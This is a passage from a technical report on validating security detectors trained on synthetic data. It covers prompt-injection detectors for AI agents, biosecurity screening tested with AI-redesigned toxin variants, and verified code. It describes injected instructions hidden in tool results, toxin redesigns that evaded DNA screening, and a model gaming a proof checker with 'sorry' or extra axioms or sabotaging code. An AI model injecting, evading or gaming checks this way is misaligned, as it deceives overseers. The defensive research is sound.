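Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, measured such a failure in Attention Tracker, a prompt-injection detector. It looks inside a language model while the model reads a user's instruction together with outside data, such as an email. The model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that weigh how much each earlier piece of text matters for what comes next. For each head, the detector calculates

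focus score = attention on the instruction ÷ (attention on the instruction + attention on the data).

If the data contains an injected instruction, attention should shift towards it and the score should fall. The detector averages the scores of the heads that show this shift most clearly. Its designers picked those heads using examples written by GPT-4, and reported that the same heads would work on other kinds of text.

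Kawasaki and Lee measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless input. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Across five language models, Attention Tracker averaged 0.97 on deepset, a collection of short, single prompts. It averaged 0.57 on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the long tool results, such as bank records, that an AI agent reads.

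The GPT-4 data was only part of the problem. Kawasaki and Lee also built AttnDA, which uses the same focus scores but learns a separate weight for every head. They trained both detectors on different data and tested them on AgentDojo, with these average AUROCs:

| Training data | Attention Tracker | AttnDA |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| deepset | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| AgentDojo | 0.62 | 0.94 |

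Attention Tracker did poorly even with the right training data. It keeps only attention heads whose focus on the instruction falls during an attack, but on AgentDojo that focus rose in about 42% of one model's heads. AttnDA can use those heads too, so its rise from 0.62 to 0.94 is better evidence of the training data's effect. The deepset examples were hardly more useful than GPT-4's, which suggests that the main problem was the difference between short prompts and long tool results.

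The AgentDojo sample had only 51 examples, split between training and testing, so the exact figures are uncertain. The drop from 0.97 is still far too large to ignore, and a team that had tested only on short prompts would have missed it.

### How synthetic data misleads a detector

A mismatch of setting is one of several faults that a test on the generator's own data can hide.

Generators often produce repetitive samples. Rollinson and Polatidis (2025), in *LLM-Generated Samples for Android Malware Detection*, trained GPT-4.1-mini on records of three malware families and had it generate more. Each record lists features such as an app's permissions and system calls. The model at first returned identical records, so the researchers had to add an example to the prompt and revise the instructions. Detectors trained on real records were nearly perfect, while those trained only on synthetic records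 gave mixed results, depending on the family. In testing, a detector trained on repetitive samples has high recall for common forms of an attack and low recall for the rest. Exact copies are easy to remove, but a thousand slight variations on one attack can make a dataset look more varied than it is.

A detector may also learn superficial patterns in the generating model's output instead of the attack itself. In two of Google's published examples, the malicious command connects to port 4444 and the harmless one listens on port 8080. If a whole dataset followed this pattern, a detector could learn to treat port 4444 as the sign of an attack and miss the same attack on another port. Google's classifier replaces numbers with placeholders, which removes this clue. The phrases and file names a model tends to repeat are harder to remove.

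*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much such clues can inflate a score. Fomin trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it read malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. AUROC was 0.996 when training and testing both included examples from every dataset, but fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. A separate classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Some of the datasets contained only attacks and others only harmless prompts, so a classifier could label those prompts correctly by recognising their source. Standard fixes, such as reweighting the examples, did not close the gap.

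Some of those datasets were not synthetic, but a generator is a source just as a dataset is. The most direct way to find surface marks is therefore to test the detector on a source it wasn't trained on.

Harmless examples can be too easy to tell apart from attacks. A detector trained without enough hard negatives (harmless examples that resemble attacks) can have few false positives on similar synthetic data but many on the work of real administrators.

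Wrong labels are harder to notice, because a test set labelled by the same model contains the same mistakes. A program can check the labels for some attacks. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) concerns cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants a script in a web page. The researchers ran the model's scripts and kept those that behaved as intended. A detector trained on the original data had an F1 of 0.9981, and adding generated scripts lowered it to 0.9978, whether or not the scripts had been checked. The generated scripts were too small a share of the data to show whether the check helps. If nobody can run the attack safely, people have to relabel a random sample.

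Some attacks are missing from a synthetic dataset because the generator cannot produce them or refuses to. *Knowledge-to-Data* (2026) used several language models to generate records of wireless network traffic. The records overlapped strongly with real ones on a two-dimensional plot, but the models had difficulty reproducing random variation in the radio signal. An attack detectable only through that variation would be missing from the training data, even if the plot showed strong overlap. Refusals can also leave gaps. OpenAI's moderation system rejected Rollinson and Polatidis's first set of training records because of words such as "malware". The only reliable way to find such gaps is to count how many real attacks the defender catches for each technique.

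### Pairing attacks with hard negatives

Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents whose training data addresses most of these faults. Its designers divided risky requests to an agent into 160 types and gave the definition of each type to 74 open-source language models. Each model wrote pairs of risky requests and similarly worded hard negatives. For example, one request might tell an agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address, and its partner might ask who has permission to open that file. Using many models keeps any one model's habits from appearing in every attack, and one model can cover cases that another misses.

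Another language model then labelled every request independently, and the designers discarded any request on which it disagreed with the writer. They removed near-duplicates separately among the attacks and among the harmless requests, to avoid breaking up the pairs. In the next round, the 74 models wrote variations on attacks that had survived, and the designers kept about 1,000 examples per type, balanced across the models. After the requests were translated into 132 other languages, a larger model checked all the labels again. About 935,000 requests remained.

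The designers tested the filter on 63,431 synthetic requests made by a similar process with different prompts, and on 3,435 requests adapted from five outside benchmarks. The largest version, with 9 billion parameters, had an F1 of 96.95% on the synthetic set and 91.29% on the outside set. F1 combines precision and recall, so this modest decline doesn't show which kind of error increased. The false positive rates below follow from the published precision, recall and sample counts.

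| Test set | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 98.6% | 95.3% | about 4% |
| Outside benchmarks | 97.6% | 85.8% | about 33% |

The filter still caught nearly every attack, but it flagged a third of the harmless requests. Hard negatives from 74 models had not prepared it for harmless requests from another source. If ordinary requests resembled those in the benchmarks, which were chosen to study attacks, this false positive rate would make the filter unusable on ordinary traffic. Some of the false positives may be disputable, because language models assigned the labels by majority vote. The best competing filter flagged about 73% of the same harmless requests, so the method may well have helped. However, the researchers did not test the pairing or the number of models separately, so it is unclear how much either contributed.

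### A second model that looks for the fakes

In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) had plenty of real, harmless questions to the chatbots of the bank JPMorgan Chase, but few attacks. Their method runs three language models in a loop. A generator takes some real questions and a description of what the filter must catch, and produces examples that break the rules. A discriminator takes one real question and one synthetic one, labels which is which, and gives reasons for its choice. An optimizer uses those reasons to rewrite the generator's instructions so that later examples are harder to tell from real questions. The loop stops after a set number of rounds or when further changes bring little improvement.

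The researchers used the results to train a small language model with 1 billion parameters and tested it only on real questions that people had labelled. They reported macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless questions. Compared with asking the generator once, the loop raised macro F1 from 0.86 to 0.92 for prompt injection and from 0.45 to 0.66 for questions outside a chatbot's subject.

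On the off-topic test, a filter that let every question through would have scored about 0.44, so the single-pass data had taught the model almost nothing. The loop made the model useful, but its accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% it would have gotten by letting everything through. The test also had only 46 off-topic questions.

In this loop, all the real questions were harmless and all the synthetic ones were harmful, a weakness that other teams could easily repeat. When the researchers let the optimizer improve the discriminator's instructions as well, the discriminator began looking for harmful text instead of synthetic text, so they had to keep its instructions fixed. The filter trained on this data could learn the opposite shortcut and flag synthetic text instead of harmful text. Its results on real attacks suggest that it mostly did not, but a test on synthetic attacks could not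 have shown this. Having the generator write harmless questions as well would remove the shortcut.

An ordinary classifier can do a simpler version of the discriminator's job. *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning* (2026) trained a classifier to separate real network records from synthetic ones, and the classifier could easily tell them apart for only one of the generators. Detectors trained on synthetic records also performed about as well as those trained on real ones. But the generators had learned from the real records they were imitating, and a team with hardly any real attacks can't do that.

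### The Paraphrase Project

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested the gene for a dangerous protein. There are almost no real attacks to learn from, so any test of the software against new threats has to use invented ones. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

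Most screening software checks for similarity to known hazardous sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids folded into a shape, and different chains can fold into similar shapes. The software might therefore miss a redesigned toxin that is still toxic.

In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, working with the protein designer David Baker, used AI to redesign the toxin ricin. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (The Tech, 2025) reports that nearly all the redesigned sequences passed the screening at four DNA companies. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening tools, then tried 10,000 altered versions of a toxin on it, and the tool caught almost none. The tool searched for long stretches that matched known toxins, and the redesign had broken those up. But the design tools preserved the structurally important parts, which gave the engineers a better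 target for screening.

The full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), used open-source design software to produce about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The screening tools flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the variants, and some tools did much worse than others. Over ten months, the researchers and the tools' makers developed patches and distributed them to DNA companies around the world. A companion report, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, gives a final detection rate of 97%, averaged across the tools and counting only the variants that computer measures rated more likely to work like the natural protein.

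Nobody made any of these variants in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. For a follow-up study, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* (2025), Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues made redesigned versions of safe proteins. A predicted shape close to the original did not guarantee that a redesigned protein kept its activity. They concluded that current design tools cannot reliably rewrite a protein so that it both works and escapes screening. Many of the 76,000 "attacks" may therefore have been mislabeled. This matters fairly little for a screening tool, because few customers have a legitimate reason to order a nonfunctional version of ricin. But the 97% measures detection of predicted threats, and the rate for working ones could be higher or lower.

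Unlike the other cases, the project also used specialised protein-design models to generate the attacks. Engineers at the screening companies developed the patches. The project is good evidence that generated attacks can expose a real gap and help people close it, but it does not show that a general model could write the attacks or the fix.

The researchers also used design tools to make variants of harmless proteins. This control is worth copying, because a screening tool that had only learned to recognise the marks of AI design would flag those variants too. In a later study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 hazardous sequences and 1,036 controls into short pieces, as a buyer might do to hide an order. Two of the four patched tools still worked well on pieces of 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA. Of the other two,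 one missed many hazardous pieces and one flagged too many controls, but newer versions of both did better. The researchers included only hazardous sequences that at least three of the tools could already detect whole, so this result does not cover the variants most likely to get through. They restricted access to the sequences.

### When the test prompts are synthetic too

In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier that looks for conversations about building nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration had supplied a list of warning signs but could not share classified information, and Anthropic could not share users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. There were more than 300 of these, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught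 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones.

Those percentages imply that only about 80 of the 300 test prompts were harmless. The classifier got 3.8% of all the prompts wrong, and every error was a missed harmful prompt. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, so harmful prompts made up 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%, of the test.

If a classifier's true false positive rate is *f*, its chance of flagging none of *n* harmless prompts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit on *f* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, which is approximately

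upper limit = 3 ÷ *n*.

With 80 prompts, the limit is about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 30 harmless conversations would still have about a 7% chance of flagging none of the 80. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

Even 3,000 prompts would be conclusive only if they resembled what users write. Once deployed, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about recent events in the Middle East. A further step, which summarised several flagged conversations together, identified them as discussions of the news. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. Anthropic described the classifier's live performance as good but gave no live false positive rate. The synthetic test was a reasonable way to find obvious faults while keeping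 both sides' information private, but it could not cover later changes in the news.

### An acceptance procedure

A team can catch most of these problems by testing in the following order before it deploys a detector.

1. **Set aside real examples before generating anything.** Nobody should use them in the generator's prompts, in training, or to choose the detector's threshold. The set should include past incidents and harmless inputs that have caused false alarms. Even a team with few real attacks usually has plenty of harmless inputs. It can run the detector on live traffic without acting on the results, have people check what it flags, and use the 3 ÷ *n* rule to decide how many inputs it needs. In a field like DNA screening, recall will still rest largely on invented attacks, and the team should report it that way.

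2. **Test on a set from a different generator.** It should come from another family of models and, if possible, from categories that someone else drew up. New prompts alone are not enough. The SingGuard designers used different prompts for their synthetic test and removed near-copies of the training data, yet the false positive rate was still about eight times higher on outside benchmarks. The set needs harmless examples as well as attacks, and the team should compare recall and false positive rates separately.

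3. **Break the results down by technique and show the number of examples.** A detector that catches all ten examples of a technique could still be missing a quarter of such attacks in general. Averages can mislead as well. The SingGuard outside set had only two examples of one kind of risk, and leaving that kind out raised the largest model's average score for identifying risks from 71% to 76%. The team should mark a technique with too few examples as untested and cover it some other way, for instance with a loose rule and human review.

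4. **Trace each failure to the data and test again.** A fall in recall across all techniques on the second generator's set suggests surface marks, while a fall in one technique suggests a gap in the original data. A rise in false positives alone points to harmless examples that were too easy. Once the team has used a test set to guide its corrections, it needs fresh examples for the final decision.

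## Generating and validating detection rules

Training a classifier takes hundreds or thousands of examples, but a model can write a detection rule from a description of one flaw or a recording of one attack. However, the model can easily write a plausible rule that never matches anything, or one that also matches ordinary traffic, so most of the work goes into testing.

### What a rule can express

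The Jira rule from Amazon's RuleForge system has two conditions. Without the punctuation of its file format, it looks like this:

```
query string   contains   ../../
path           equals     /plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig
match if       both conditions hold
```

Each condition names a part of the web request, a comparison and a value. The path is the address inside the add-on, and the query string contains the name of the file the attacker wants to steal. The path condition alone would match normal use of that part of the add-on, and the "../../" condition alone would match attacks on many other programs. Together they describe this attack closely, but they can't show whether it succeeded, because the rule checks only the request, not the server's reply.

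Suricata rules can also count events. For example, one public rule described in *RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) alerts when one internal computer opens at least 70 connections to port 135 within 60 seconds. Other rules apply only if an earlier rule has matched in the same connection. When traffic is encrypted, a network rule has much less to match, mainly the server's name and the pattern of connections.

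### How RuleForge makes a rule

The US National Vulnerability Database published more than 48,000 flaws in 2025. According to Garg and colleagues, it published over 15 times more high-severity flaws than an internal team could write rules for by hand. Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses agentic AI for vulnerability detection at global scale* describes the manual process. An analyst found code that exploited the flaw, studied it, wrote a rule, ran it on traffic logs, adjusted it until it worked well enough, and passed it to a colleague for review. RuleForge automates everything except the review:

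1. Each week, the system collects descriptions of flaws from Nuclei, an open-source vulnerability scanner. These include example attack requests. RuleForge gives priority to flaws that let an outsider run commands or bypass a login, and to flaws that attackers are already exploiting.
2. A language model writes five candidate rules in parallel, with different amounts of randomness. Each candidate can go through up to five revisions if it fails a check.
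3. The model also writes ten test requests, seven malicious and three harmless. A candidate must classify at least eight correctly.
4. A judging model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, estimates the probability that the rule misses some of the described attacks, and the probability that it targets something merely associated with the flaw. Subtracting each estimate from 1 gives a sensitivity score and a specificity score. The candidate needs 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity. If it falls short, the judging model's reasons go back to the generator.
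5. The system runs the rule on real web traffic, using up to 5 billion randomly sampled records a month. The rule must match between 10 and 500 internet addresses, and Amazon's threat data must label more than 70% of them as malicious. This check covers only rules that don't inspect the body of a request.
6. A security engineer reviews the best surviving rule and approves it or sends it back with comments.

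A rule passes the synthetic tests if it matches the labels on at least eight of the ten requests. The pass mark is this low because the model sometimes mislabels the requests it writes. A rule that flags all seven attacks and two of the three harmless requests would pass, and one that flags every request would fall only one short.

Real traffic is a much harder test, but only for flaws that attackers have begun to exploit. Until then, correct and broken rules both match nothing, so the test can't distinguish them. Addresses with a bad reputation also send many kinds of attack, so a rule could pass by catching general probing instead of attacks on the flaw it is meant for.

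The judging model can examine a rule before any attack. Amazon uses a separate model call for this because the generator's confidence in its own rules was always between 0.7 and 0.9, which did not help to tell good rules from bad. Asking the judging model how likely a rule was to have a fault gave better estimates than asking how likely it was to be right, and questions based on what engineers look for worked better than general ones.

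### Results at Amazon

Garg and colleagues tested the judging model on 100 rules, using the traffic check to decide which were good. Its AUROC was 0.75, so it scored a good rule above a bad one three times in four. That is useful for discarding weak candidates early, but too unreliable for approving rules. The researchers also compared the model's written reasons with an expert's on nine rules. The model and the expert agreed on six, which the researchers note could easily be chance. On the other three, the model missed limitations that the expert had found.

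They then ran RuleForge twice on the same 50 vulnerabilities, first with only the synthetic tests and then with the judging model as well. The second run produced the same number of good rules, but 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no addresses. The researchers give only percentages, and with 50 vulnerabilities a two-thirds drop could be from 15 to 5 or from 3 to 1. The generator also received written advice in the second run, but only the number of tests a rule had passed in the first, so some of the improvement may come from better feedback rather than better selection.

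In the last four months of 2025, RuleForge produced more than four times as many rules as people did (336% more). Amazon limited how many vulnerabilities RuleForge processed so that reviewers could keep up. If the team alone could cover about one high-severity flaw in 15, adding RuleForge at the same relative rate would bring coverage to roughly one in three. However, the 336% figure measures only rule output, and a rule may never catch an attack.

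Amazon applies the rules to data such as requests to its MadPot decoy servers and probable attacks that another internal system has already flagged. Attacks are much more common in that data than in ordinary web traffic, so the same rules would have lower precision on a normal website.

RuleForge depends on Nuclei, which covers only some published flaws. In a small trial, Garg and colleagues instead gave RuleForge ten ordinary descriptions of flaws, mostly from the National Vulnerability Database. It wrote eight rules, and reviewers considered four of them usable, some only after minor changes or with low confidence. Reviewers most often rejected a rule because no rule about web requests could have caught the attack. RuleForge declined to write a rule when the researchers deliberately left out essential information, but it often failed to decline when a flaw was unsuitable.

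### Revising a rule with counterexamples

A judging model's criticism may be wrong. Counterexample-guided synthesis gives the generator something more definite, an actual input on which its proposal fails.

Suppose a router's settings page has a field for an address to test, and an attacker enters an address followed by a semicolon and a command. The generator might first propose a rule that flags any entry longer than 20 characters. A checker runs this rule on recorded harmless traffic and finds that it flags a long but ordinary address. The generator receives that address and has to find a condition that separates it from the attack, such as containing a semicolon. The process repeats until the checker finds no more failures or the generator runs out of attempts.

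*Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* (Yamamoto and Katsurai, 2026) applied this method to 281 known flaws in routers and other connected devices, using Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model reads one attack request, picks the field through which the attack probably enters, and writes a short Python test for malicious values. The checker runs that test on harmless values from real devices. It also sends the attack to a mock server, written by the model, to confirm that the chosen field affects the server's behavior. If no test passes within 13 rounds, the system produces no rule. Otherwise, ordinary code builds a Suricata rule from the original request and the model's analysis.

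The method produced a working rule for 81.5% of the attacks, and none of the rules flagged any of 281 harmless communications. Without the loop, it produced working rules for 41.3%. A version that didn't tell the model why a proposal had failed reached 57.8%, so most of the benefit came from this diagnosis.

The versions without the loop or the diagnosis also had no false positives, so the experiment doesn't show that counterexamples prevent them. The rules more likely avoid false positives because each applies to only one address and one field. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, zero false positives in 281 trials is also compatible with a true rate of about 1%.

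Yamamoto and Katsurai tested each rule on the request it came from, so the 81.5% doesn't measure recall on new attacks. The final rule uses the attack value from the original request and doesn't include the Python test that passed the checks. A rule built around one attacker's command may therefore miss the same attack with a different command.

*GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) has the model repair old rules when such variants appear. If a new attack gets past the existing rules, the model decides whether it is a variant of an attack they already cover. If it is, the model rewrites the rule for the old attack instead of adding a separate one, and the new version must catch both the new attack and a stored example of the old one. In Yamamoto and Katsurai's comparison, which did not test repair, GRIDAI detected 69.5% of the attacks with a false positive rate of 0.5%.

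### Writing rules from malware traffic

Analysts sometimes have a suspicious program but no description of what it does. RuleAutoPilot runs the program in a sandbox (an isolated test computer), records its network traffic and writes Suricata rules from the recording. Much of that traffic is routine, such as update checks and clock synchronisation, so the system first removes connections that match patterns from 981 harmless programs. This discards 88.8% of the background connections but also 2.0% of the relevant ones.

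A language model then writes rules for what remains. Each rule must load in Suricata, fire on the malware recording, and not fire on recordings of harmless programs. A rule that fails any of these tests can be repaired up to three times. Ur Rehman and colleagues measured the effect of the tests using the open model gpt-oss-120b and 1,296 malware recordings. The tests raised F1 from 0.443 to 0.539, mostly because rules had to fire on the malware. Testing on harmless recordings had little effect on F1 but cut the false positive rate on such recordings from 0.128% to 0.006%.

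F1 here measures agreement with experts. The researchers ran a public set of expert-written rules on each recording and checked whether the generated rules flagged the same connections. On 200 of the recordings, they also compared RuleAutoPilot with Claude Code, a general coding agent, with both using Claude Opus 5:

| | RuleAutoPilot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.656 | 0.623 |
| Precision | 0.618 | 0.536 |
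| Recall | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| Connections flagged, relative to expert rules | 1.5 times as many | 11 times as many |
| Tokens per recording | 31,000 | 1,246,000 |

The two systems have similar F1 scores but make different errors. Claude Code missed very little but flagged eleven times as many connections as the experts' rules did, which would overwhelm most teams. RuleAutoPilot missed more but was far more selective, and it used about a fortieth of the tokens.

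Neither score is high enough for unattended use. On average, more than a third of the connections that RuleAutoPilot's rules flagged were ones the experts' rules had not flagged. Some may have been valid signs of malware that the experts hadn't used, which the score counts as errors, but someone would have to check. Passing all three tests doesn't guarantee that a rule detects the malware either. In the larger run with gpt-oss-120b, 95 recordings produced valid rules that flagged none of the relevant connections. Such a rule can fire on routine activity recorded alongside the malware.

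The harmless recordings came from single programs in a sandbox, and traffic on an office network is far more varied. The rules worked fairly well on other samples of the same malware family, with an F1 of 0.67 against 0.75 for the experts' rules. Ur Rehman and colleagues did not consider attackers who change their traffic to avoid the rules.

### Discarding unreliable malware rules

In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro write rules from behaviour reports, which list what a program did in a sandbox, such as the files it created and the settings it changed. When they asked Gemini to classify 1,000 programs directly from these reports, it caught 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs.

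In one of those false alarms, Gemini called a harmless program malicious partly because it changed the proxy settings, which control how the computer connects to the internet. The researchers had Gemini turn this suspicion into a rule and ran the rule on 7,006 harmless programs. It flagged 158 of them, so the behaviour was a poor sign of malware. Writing the suspicion as a rule let the researchers test it on thousands of programs, which a verdict on a single program does not allow.

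Gemini wrote 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples. The researchers kept a rule only if it had valid syntax, matched the sample it came from, flagged none of the 7,006 harmless programs, caused errors on fewer than 10% of files and finished within five minutes. This left 8,648 rules. Many described the same behaviour, so the researchers sorted them into 2,396 groups.

Together, the surviving rules still flagged 1.6% of harmless programs over the following 12 months. A test on 7,006 programs is too small to find very rare errors, and these errors add up across thousands of rules. If each of the 2,396 groups wrongly flagged one harmless program in 150,000, and no two groups flagged the same one, the total would be 1.6%.

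Saul and colleagues compared several detectors over those 12 months. The static classifier in the table analyzes a program's file without running it. The last column shows the precision calculated from the formula when one program in 1,000 is malware.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 94.2% | 1.60% | 6% |
| Rules, with Gemini deciding uncertain cases | 93.6% | 0.24% | 28% |
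| Static classifier, trained once | 93.6% | 0.10% | 48% |
| Static classifier, retrained monthly | 95.8% | 0.08% | 55% |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 76% |

Trident takes a majority vote of the rules, the static classifier trained once, and Gemini, which it consults only when the other two disagree. It is the best detector in the table, but it is not a narrow defender because it needs the general model at run time. The rules alone are a narrow defender, but at that base rate 94% of their alarms would be false. The published comparison does not include results for the rules and the classifier combined without Gemini, which would be the most useful results for a team that wants to keep the model offline.

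The static classifier aged much worse than the rules. Its F1 fell from 0.975 to 0.91 over the year, while Trident's stayed at about 0.975. Even for malware families in its training data, the share of samples the classifier missed rose from 3.6% in the first test month to 15.3% in the last, while the share missed by the Gemini-backed rules fell from 5.4% to 3.4%. Malware developers can easily change a file's contents, but new versions often keep the same methods of hiding or surviving a restart. The rules mainly missed malware whose behaviour reports were nearly empty because the program had crashed or detected the sandbox.

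The main test used malware from 2019 and 2020, which Gemini may have encountered in training. Saul and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with samples from 2026, using the closely related Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new rules alone caught 93.9% of 589 test samples, so memorised malware probably doesn't explain the result. This second test included no new harmless programs, so it didn't measure false positives on current software.

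### Comparing generated rules with human ones

Bertiger, Filar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity*, compared LLM-generated email detection rules with rules written by human experts. The researchers work for Sublime Security, which makes the system they tested. For each comparison, they removed one human-written rule from the system's reference material and gave the system one malicious email that the rule would have caught. The system then wrote its own rule, and the researchers ran both rules on about 45,000 emails.

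Across the 11 pairs of rules with published results, the human rules made 3,345 correct detections and the generated rules made 740, or 22% as many. Precision was about 98% for both. Two pairs account for most of the gap. In one of them, the human rule for fraudulent emails with a mismatched reply address caught 1,557 and the generated rule caught 35. In the other nine pairs, the generated rules made about 65% as many correct detections as the human rules. One of these generated rules, for emails impersonating the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, caught 116 against the human rule's 33, but also had 16 false positives against 2.

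The human rule writers had the advantage of having studied many examples, while the system had only one, so the comparison mainly shows that rules written from one example tend to be narrow. A narrow rule can still get a high overall score, because the researchers' score averages precision with the share of flagged emails that were malicious and that no other rule caught. For fake voicemail notifications, the generated rule scored 0.917 with 6 correct detections, while the human rule scored 0.826 with 304. A team that ranks rules by such a score should also look at how many attacks each rule catches.

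In *Beyond the Syntax* (July 2026), Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues asked ten security practitioners and researchers to review generated network rules. The participants judged only 37.5% of the rules positively, and more than 70% of the time they said they would not deploy a rule as it was. They found rules that monitored the wrong port, and one that detected file-sharing traffic although its alert message described password guessing. Their most common complaint was that the rules were too general and would flag normal traffic.

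These rules came from DeepSeek-R1 70B, which is much weaker than today's frontier models, and the generating system checked only their syntax. The result is therefore stronger evidence for testing rules on traffic than against generated rules in general. Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, also found that valid syntax was a poor guide to quality, since several general models wrote well-formed rules with weak detection logic.

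The study also raises doubts about human review as the final safeguard. Participants rejected the rules for the simplest network 70% of the time, with high confidence. But 60% accepted the rule they saw for one of the most complex networks, and some of their comments covered only part of it. That rule may have been better, but Di Filippo and colleagues think the amount of background information made it harder to check. The four participants with the most experience of detection systems still found specific faults in complex cases. A team that relies on review therefore needs experienced reviewers with enough time to study each rule in the context of the network it will protect.

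## Generating code with a proof of correctness

Running a detection rule on recorded traffic shows how it behaves on that traffic, but its behaviour on other traffic remains a matter of judgement. For some properties of a program, a frontier model can write a mathematical proof that they hold for every possible input. Generated code without such a proof is still risky. Veracode, which sells security-testing tools, tested 18 models and found that they produced vulnerable code 38% of the time, according to TechRadar's *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks*.

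### Why nobody has to trust the model

A specification states what a program must do and can leave open how the program does it. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gives the example of a program that adds two binary numbers. The specification requires every digit to be 0 or 1 and the result to equal the sum of the two inputs. It doesn't describe how to carry a digit.

The model writes both the program and the proof. A proof checker, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules of logic. If a step fails, the model gets the error message and tries again. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it. Once the checker accepts a proof, engineers can deploy the program alone.

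The trusted base is everything the guarantee depends on that the proof does not establish. It contains the specification and the checker, and usually the compiler that turns the program into machine code and the processor that runs it. The model is not part of the trusted base, so even a model trying to sabotage the program could not make the adding program return a wrong sum. It could make the program needlessly slow, though, because the specification doesn't cover speed.

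A model can also try to satisfy the checker without proving anything. Lean, a language widely used for proofs, accepts the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof and lets users add axioms, statements the checker accepts without proof. The strict check in *AXLE* (2026), a set of Lean tools, compares the finished file with a separate copy of the statement to be proved and allows only three standard axioms.

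In November 2026 the Lean community took similar precautions with a proof far too long for anyone to read. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two separate tools confirmed that the proved statement matched the definition already in Lean's mathematics library. The main theorems used only the three standard axioms.

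Lean has had bugs, so the volunteers also ran checkers written in other programming languages, which are unlikely to have the same bugs. Two of the checkers come with proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*. All the checkers read an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere. The community certified the result within a day.

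The mathematicians started with a statement that was already in the library, but someone who wants a program proved correct usually has to write the statement first.

### From a written standard to a parser

A parser reads an incoming message and splits it into fields. It is often the first code to handle an attacker's bytes, so a parser that reliably rejects malformed messages is a narrow defender. Programmers often write parsers by hand from a standard in ordinary English. The Linux parser for TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, had a flaw for nearly 20 years that let it read outside its memory buffer.

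Microsoft's EverParse produces such parsers. An engineer describes the message format in a small language called 3D, and the tool turns the description into C code with a proof. According to Ramananandro in *EverParse*, the proof guarantees that the code stays inside the buffer, its arithmetic never overflows, it accepts every valid message and rejects every invalid one, and it reads each byte at most once. The last guarantee matters when an attacker can change a message in memory after the parser has checked it.

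*Hardening Attack Surfaces* (Swamy, Ramananandro and Rastogi, 2022) reports that these parsers replaced handwritten code for nearly 100 kinds of message in the Windows kernel. Most of them protect Hyper-V, which runs several virtual machines on one computer, from malicious packets sent by those machines. The parsers add less than 2% to running time, but people wrote the descriptions over a period of 18 months.

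Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *3DGen*, gave that job to GPT-4, a model from 2023, for 20 internet formats:

1. One instance of the model extracts the requirements from the standard. A second, which has the 3D manual, writes a description, and a third runs the tools and passes on the results.
2. The 3D compiler checks the description for errors of syntax and type, which the model then corrects.
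3. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, finds messages that a description accepts and others that it rejects. The researchers generated 200 test messages per format in this way and added some real ones.
4. Wireshark, a common tool for analysing network traffic, labels each test message as valid or invalid. If the description disagrees with a label, the model revises it, up to 15 times.
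5. EverParse compiles the finished description into C and proves that the code matches it.

The first four steps are testing, and the proof begins only at the fifth. In this design the model also writes the specification, which is the part that no proof checker can confirm.

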